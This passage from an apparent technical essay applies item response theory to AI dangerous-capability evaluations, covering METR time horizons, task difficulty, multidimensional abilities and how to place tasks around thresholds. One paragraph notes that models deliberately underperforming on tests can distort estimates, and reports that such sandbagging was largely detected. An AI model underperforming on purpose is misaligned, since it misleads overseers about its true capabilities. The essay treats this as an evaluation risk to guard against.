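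The reanalysis by ErnestScribbler in November 2026 carried the uncertainty in human times through to the models' horizons. Random errors widened the intervals only slightly, but systematic errors do not cancel. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. The doubling time of the trend changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons equally does not affect the growth rate. Such an error could still change whether a model reaches a threshold set in hours.

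The known biases are also in opposite directions. METR's averages leave out people who gave up on a task that would have taken them much longer. The HCAST contributor points out that a task that takes people 1 to 10 hours could therefore have about the same recorded time as one that takes 1 to 100 hours. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

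The tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely than others to have times that are too high by chance. The same selection effect inflates estimates of discrimination. Barry tried to correct for it by adding more noise to the task lengths, observing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Barry considers the size of this correction very uncertain and cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A cruder check, which capped all task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

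ErnestScribbler also raises a possible bias that no one can test with the published data. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, which would also distort the growth rate.

### Does a longer task mean a harder one for AI?

Even perfect timings of human work would measure only how difficult tasks are for people. Nguyen and Fithian estimated difficulty for AI from AI models' results on METR's suite. In their Rasch-type model, average difficulty follows a flexible curve in the logarithm of human time, and individual tasks and task families can deviate from that curve.

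The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less extra ability to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A designer could not use human time to find tasks at a threshold inside the flat region, because a 25-minute task is barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one.

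To check the flexible curve, Nguyen and Fithian used it to predict results on task families they had left out of the fit. It predicted them better than the straight line did on all 12 measures they used. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of those models, the horizon estimated with the flexible curve fell outside METR's 95% interval.

*BRIDGE* (2026) fitted a two-parameter model to AI results on several benchmarks and found that task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. This is compatible with the previous finding, because a straight line can fit a wide range well and still miss a flat stretch within it, where a threshold might lie.

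Nguyen and Fithian add that nothing guarantees the line will continue for longer tasks. It could flatten or steepen beyond 30 hours, and an analysis that assumes a straight line would not detect the change. This matters for tasks that no model has passed, because their difficulty is estimated entirely by extending the line.

Outside software, the time a task takes humans may predict very little about whether an AI will succeed at it. In its study of other domains, METR excluded a benchmark if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25 per doubling of task length. At that slope, a model that passes half of the tasks of one length still passes 30% of tasks ten times as long. At the average slope on METR's suite, it would pass only 12%. According to Nguyen and Fithian, earlier work found only a weak link between human time and AI success in video understanding and across a broad range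 of economically relevant tasks. Anyone who wanted to estimate the difficulty of biology tasks from how long they take a scientist would first have to show that this time predicts AI success.

### When models differ in more than one ability

Difficulty is a single number only if the models differ mainly in one ability. Suppose a cyber suite has 20 tasks in writing exploits and 20 in navigating a network, all with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. Model A has an ability of 2 in exploits and −2 in navigation, and model B has 0 in both. Each scores 20 out of 40 on average. If a complete attack requires one step of each kind, model B succeeds 25% of the time and model A only 10%. If the threshold concerns exploits alone, model A is more dangerous, with an 88% chance of success compared with 50% for model B. More tasks of the same kinds would measure the total score more precisely but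 would not separate the two models.

In the eight safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied, one trait explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. Models' truthfulness was almost uncorrelated with how strictly they refused requests (correlation 0.01). Models that scored well at refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful. A total score over these benchmarks would therefore reward opposite tendencies. Dangerous capabilities may correlate more strongly with one another than safety behaviours do, but the published suite totals are not enough to check this.

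Land and Bikel found smaller departures in a different setting. Six of their models were reward models, which AI developers train to judge other models' answers. Given their overall ability, these models did better than expected on benchmarks of human preference and worse than expected on factual questions in mathematics and science. The typical departure was 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of ability across models, which could put a model that is near a threshold on the wrong side of it.

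When a test draws on several abilities, an item's difficulty also depends on who takes it. Hu and colleagues flagged items on which stronger models did significantly worse than weaker ones. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, they flagged 4% of the items when all six models came from the Qwen2.5 family, but 28% when the models came from different families. On GPQA, which contains hard science questions, they flagged about half of the items with every group of models. Some of these reversals come from faulty questions or answer keys. Others may arise because the models have different strengths. If so, difficulties estimated from one developer's models may not hold for another's.

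Models that deliberately underperform can distort estimates of both their ability and the tasks' difficulty. However, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues detected at least 80% of the cases in which a prompt told a model to underperform selectively, with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Regularization has the most direct support, since it roughly doubled the share of discrimination that survived re-estimation. A designer can also select items using one group of models and calculate the test's precision from another, which removes the bias from selection. Both groups must be large enough, which is possible when splitting 192 models in half but not when splitting 26.

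With very few models, it may be better not to estimate separate discriminations. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected the assumption of equal discrimination on all eight of their benchmarks, where the fitted values varied roughly tenfold. But on METR's smaller set of models, Nguyen and Fithian confirmed Barry's finding that one shared slope predicts better than a separate slope for each AI model.

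Nguyen and Fithian's predictions for left-out tasks are also good evidence for combining human time with models' results. Their method uses both when a task has mixed results, but when every model has failed a task, it relies mainly on human time and can attach a realistic margin of error. They tested the method, though, on new families of tasks within the existing range of lengths. A closer test of the threshold problem would be to estimate the difficulty of the hardest tasks from older models alone, and then check how well the estimates predict newer models' results.

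Collecting results from more models should help estimate the difficulty of tasks in the middle of the range. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a science of AI evaluation needs results for each item, not only totals. *Every Eval Ever*, which provides a place to store such results, says that a shortage of data often limited earlier uses of item response theory. But estimating the difficulty of the hardest tasks requires strong models, which neither paper can supply.

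Other proposals have less support. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using the probability that a model assigns to an answer, along with whether the model passes or fails. In principle, this can distinguish a near miss from a hopeless failure. The paper's simulations assume that the probabilities and the pass rates follow the same curve, so they cannot show whether real models behave that way. The method also suits questions with a fixed answer better than tasks that take a model hours.

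*Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* suggests recording several attributes of each task instead of human time alone, such as the cost of the labour, the value of a solution, and how much information a person had to give an AI model when they did the task together. The last measure could distinguish among tasks that every model fails alone, since some may need only a small hint and others a nearly complete solution. Researchers would still have to show that it predicts which tasks later models pass first.

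## When is a wide spread of difficulty the better choice?

Concentrating tasks at a threshold works best when the designer knows where the threshold lies, has a single decision to make, and can replace the suite as models improve. Designers of capability suites often lack at least one of these advantages.

### An uncertain cut

In the forty-item example, a designer who puts every item at one difficulty loses much of the benefit if the true cut is elsewhere. With a discrimination of 1, this peaked test gives an information of 10 at its peak, but only 7.9 one logit away and 1.8 three logits away. The same items spread over eight logits give 4.8, 4.7 and 3.7 at those three points. The peaked test gives more information at the true cut only if the cut lies within about 1.9 logits of the peak.

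With a discrimination of 2, that limit shrinks to about 1.3 logits, and tasks that discriminate better lose far more precision when they are all placed too far from the true cut. If the true cut is three logits from the peak, the peaked test has a standard error of 1.6 logits at the cut, compared with 0.34 for the spread test.

The likelihood of such a mistake depends on how the designer located the cut. If human working times were systematically wrong by a factor of 2.3, the size of error that ErnestScribbler considered, a cut set in hours would move by only about 0.7 logits at METR's average slope. But Google's two sets of cyber challenges lie at least two logits apart, and the critical level could be anywhere between them. If the uncertainty about the cut follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one logit, the peaked test is better about 95% of the time with a discrimination of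 1, and 81% of the time with a discrimination of 2.

A designer can also spread the items over only the range of plausible cut scores. The next table covers the case where the cut lies within two logits of the designer's best guess.

| Arrangement of forty items | Information at the best guess, a = 1 | Lowest within 2 logits, a = 1 | Information at the best guess, a = 2 | Lowest within 2 logits, a = 2 |
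|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the best guess | 10 | 4.2 | 40 | 2.8 |
| Spread over 4 logits | 7.6 | 4.8 | 19.3 | 10.0 |
| Spread over 8 logits | 4.8 | 4.4 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| Near the best worst case | 5.4 | 5.3 | 14.1 | 13.6 |

The four-logit spread is more precise than the eight-logit one everywhere in the plausible range for the cut, though only barely at the edges. Half the items in the wider test have difficulties where the cut cannot be.

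The last row comes from a rule called maximin, which maximizes the lowest information anywhere in the range. With a discrimination of 1, it puts about half the items 1.65 logits below the best guess and half 1.65 logits above it. With a discrimination of 2, those two clusters would leave a dip between them, so a good arrangement is 15 items in each and 10 in the middle. van der Linden and Boekkooi-Timminga (1989), in *A Maximin Model for Test Design with Practical Constraints*, turned the idea into a method for assembling tests. The designer specifies only the relative shape of the information curve, and a linear programming algorithm makes the curve as high as the item pool allows:

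maximize y, subject to Σ xᵢIᵢ(θₖ) ≥ rₖy at each chosen ability θₖ, and Σ xᵢ = 40

As before, xᵢ marks the chosen items. The numbers rₖ set the shape of the information target. If they are all 1, the algorithm maximizes the worst case. A designer who considers the middle of the range more likely can use a larger rₖ there. The result also depends on the pool, as de Gruijter showed for flat information targets. If a pool has few hard tasks, the hard end of the range limits y, however many easier tasks are available.

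If the items cover a range of difficulty, a developer who later moves the threshold within that range can reuse the old results, although spreading the items does not reduce the uncertainty about where the threshold lies. That uncertainty is therefore a good reason to cover the plausible thresholds, but not the whole scale.

### Several cuts

Many safety frameworks base more than one decision on the same ability. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how companies specify the point at which a model may need further assessment, stronger safeguards or both. Google separates these decisions by setting an alert threshold below the critical one, and OpenAI has High and Critical levels.

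*The Sample Strategy of a Test Information Function in Computerized Test Design* argues that designers should set information targets at the boundaries between ability classes rather than at abilities that represent the classes. For OpenAI's two levels, that means one target at the boundary of High and another at the boundary of Critical, with no special precision needed for a model in the middle of the High band.

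If a test has two cuts, its items have to cover both. The table compares two forty-item tests, one with twenty items at each cut and the other with all forty midway between the cuts.

| Distance between the cuts (logits) | Information at each cut, a = 1: midway | a = 1: twenty at each | a = 2: midway | a = 2: twenty at each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4 | 8.9 | 31.5 | 28.4 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 16.8 | 21.4 |
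| 3 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 7.2 | 20.2 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 20.0 |

When the cuts are close together, a single peak between them serves both. Some exams set an upper bound for failing and, slightly above it, a lower bound for passing. Theunissen, in *Some Applications of Optimization Algorithms in Test Design and Adaptive Testing*, notes the odd consequence that people between the bounds are among those measured most precisely, although they are disregarded. Two peaks become better when the cuts are about 3 logits apart if the items have a discrimination of 1, or about 1.5 logits apart if they have a discrimination of 2.

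When the cuts are far apart and the items are split equally between them, the test provides about half as much information at each cut as a test devoted to that cut, so the standard error rises by about 40%. The designer can also split the items unequally. A false alarm at an early-warning level may lead only to an extra assessment, so a developer could put 10 items there and 30 at the threshold. With a discrimination of 2 and distant cuts, the standard errors would be about 0.32 logits at the early-warning level and 0.18 at the threshold.

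For more complicated targets, Theunissen describes a simple algorithm by Verstralen. The computer finds the cut where the test is furthest below its information target and adds the unused item that is most informative there. It then subtracts that item's information from the remaining shortfall at every cut, and repeats until it has met all the targets. In the trials so far, the result was optimal or very close to it.

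When two cuts are four logits apart, clustering half the items at each cut still gives more information at the cuts than spreading them over eight logits centred between the cuts. The information at each cut is 5.4 rather than 4.4 with a discrimination of 1, and 20.0 rather than 9.8 with a discrimination of 2. The best design would resemble a wide spread only if a framework had many cuts along the scale.

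### A moving frontier

Models improve so fast that a suite peaked at one level may soon be too easy for the newest ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the best models' capabilities were growing at a rate equivalent to multiplying METR's time horizon by 7.6 each year. At METR's average slope, that is about 1.8 logits a year. If a model passes half the tasks in a peaked suite, its successor a year later would pass 85%, and the successor a year after that would pass 97%. The suite would give half as much information about the first successor as about the original model, and a ninth as much about the second.

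This is less of a problem for a verdict than it seems. The threshold does not rise as models improve, and a model that passes nearly every task at the threshold is almost certainly above it. The developer needs new tasks only for the next threshold.

A wide spread of difficulty is better for forecasting when models will reach a threshold. The developer has to compare models that are still well below the threshold with each other and with later models, on a common scale. A suite on which the early models all score zero cannot measure the start of the trend.

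Ho and colleagues built such a scale by joining 38 benchmarks. They fitted the two-parameter logistic curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models, treating each benchmark as a single item. The benchmarks can be placed on one scale because some models were tested on several of them. The method uses each model's average score on a benchmark instead of its results on single questions, because only the average is published for many benchmarks.

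Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes and regularly updates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* includes a narrow test, ARC-AGI, and a wide one, WeirdML, with the same difficulty of 145.4. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML. If their scores were equally noisy, ARC-AGI's error would be 38% as large as WeirdML's for a model at 145.4. WeirdML would be more precise for models more than about 18 points above or below that difficulty.

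A forum post, *A benchmark is a sensor*, calculates how quickly a benchmark loses precision near its top scores. In its simple model, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, determines a model's ECI to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within 4. The post assumes that scores are equally noisy at every level, but notes that they usually vary less near the extremes. If the noise shrinks as in Epoch AI's own model, the margin at 95% is about 1.7 points, still more than twice the margin at 50%.

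Combining tests has already changed a judgement about a dangerous capability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined claims that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. Some of the confusion came from tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and some from benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. Epoch AI put about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, on one scale. On that scale, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead.

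The joined scale is weakest above the level of most existing models, where a threshold is likely to be. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had scored well on them. In simulations, their method usually detected a sudden acceleration in progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations that had no acceleration. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that its cyber scale cannot show long-term progress in cyber skills, because the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

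The links can be imprecise. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models' horizons on METR's original suite and on Time Horizon 1.1. If the new suite had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, the slope of the new horizons against the old on a log scale would be 1. It was 1.21, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39, so two models whose horizons differed tenfold on the old suite would differ about sixteenfold on the new one. With only seven models, the comparison could reliably detect departures from 1 of about 25% or more, and detecting a departure of 10% would take about 31 models.

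*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* raises a different objection, that a single scale of difficulty cannot represent benchmarks that are trivial for people but hard for AI models. It fits four abilities instead of one.

Tracking progress therefore calls for tasks ranging from what current models can do up to the threshold and beyond. A series of narrower tests can cover this range instead of a single suite, provided that neighbouring tests overlap enough for some models to get mixed results on both. Google's two cyber sets lacked that overlap for Gemini 3 Pro.

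### Noticing a crossing in time

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) examines what happens when tests cover only part of the scale. Danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and AI models become one level more dangerous at each time step. The test suite has a detection rate r(y) at each level y, which is higher where the tests are better. Tests above a model's true level never detect the ability. Testers estimate the model's danger as the highest level at which any test detects the ability.

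The chance of never noticing that models have crossed the threshold, even after they reach level 10, is

C = exp(−∫ r(y) dy), with the integral running from the threshold to 10

Detection rates of 2 for strong tests and 0.5 for weak tests reproduce the paper's figures. If weak tests cover the whole scale evenly, the chance of missing the crossing, C, is exp(−2.5), or 8%, and testers who notice the crossing are 1.5 time steps late on average. With strong tests, the average delay is half a step. If the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of missing the crossing rises to about 40% with weak tests and 9% with strong ones. If serious testing starts only at level 6, testers with strong tests still notice the crossing eventually, but about one time step later than if the tests had covered the whole scale.

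These results support testing above the threshold, and Bova and colleagues also argue for testing below it. Without tests near the current frontier, nobody can tell that models are approaching the threshold, and a developer may have no safeguards ready when they reach it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the frontier and tests of more severe dangers.

That advice does not require an even spread. In the same model, suppose a developer takes half the effort used for the evenly spread weak tests and concentrates it between levels 5 and 6. The chance of missing the crossing stays at 8%, but the average delay falls from 1.5 time steps to 0.3, and the other half of the effort can go to tests near the frontier. Bova and colleagues say that if forecasts were accurate, the best strategy would be to put all resources at the next danger level and just before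 it.

The model leaves out false alarms, and the paper reports that detection rates were hard to infer from real evaluations, so the percentages are only illustrative. The model also assumes that tests below the threshold do not help detect a crossing. In item response theory, however, passing a run of tasks slightly easier than the cut is evidence that an AI model is above it. The need for warning therefore favours two concentrations of tasks, one near the current frontier and one at and just above the threshold, which merge as AI models approach the threshold.

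### Screening an unfamiliar model

A developer usually has a fair idea of a new model's ability from its predecessor, but a government institute testing another country's model may have almost none. Wright and Douglas's rule sets the spread of difficulty at four times the standard deviation of the uncertainty about ability, so a standard deviation of two logits would give an eight-logit range.

A few tasks are enough to cover such a range roughly. For example, five tasks with a discrimination of 1 could be spaced two logits apart, from −4 to 4. A model that passed one, two, three or four of them would have an estimated ability of about −3.1, −1, 1 or 3.1, with a standard error of about 1.4 logits in the middle of the range. If the other 35 items of a forty-item test are all at a cut of 0, the test's information at the cut is 9.2, compared with 10 if all forty items were there.

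Theunissen applied automated assembly to this kind of two-stage test. The designer calculates every ability estimate that the short first stage could produce, divides their range into one segment for each second-stage test, and builds each test to be precise over its segment. The first stage then needs no cut scores of its own.

With only one threshold, screening saves little testing. The sequential test needs about eight tasks at the cut to classify a model two logits above it, so testers could start at the cut. Screening is more useful when testers must choose between thresholds, or when the tasks at a threshold are so expensive that running even a few on a weak model would be wasteful. Screening does justify covering the whole scale, but only with a handful of tasks.

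### Breadth and precision

Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser set out the classical form of this trade-off in *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions* (1957; reviewed in *Psychometrika* by Green, 1958). They borrowed two terms from communication engineering, using "bandwidth" for the range of matters a test covers and "fidelity" for how precisely it measures each one. In a fixed testing time, an employer can learn a little about many traits or a lot about one. Breadth is worth more when the employer has several decisions to make, or can check a rough first impression before acting on it.

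Personnel psychologists later argued over whether to test job applicants on narrow traits or broad ones. *Bandwidth-fidelity dilemma in personality measurement for personnel selection* observes that most of them seemed to assume narrow measures were better, but defends broad ones for predicting something as complex as job performance. A capability threshold can be just as complex. Google's level for automating AI research covers all the work of a research team, so a precise test of one skill would be a poor guide to whether a model has reached it.

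This is an argument for a broad range of subjects, which a suite can have without a broad range of difficulty. Forty tasks at the cut could cover four skills with ten tasks each. If the skills all reflect one ability and the tasks have a discrimination of 1, the information about that ability is still 10. If they are separate abilities, the information about each is only 2.5, which gives a standard error of 0.63 logits. Adding tasks near the plausible cuts in each skill would reduce that error. Trivial or hopelessly hard tasks would add almost no information about any of the four.
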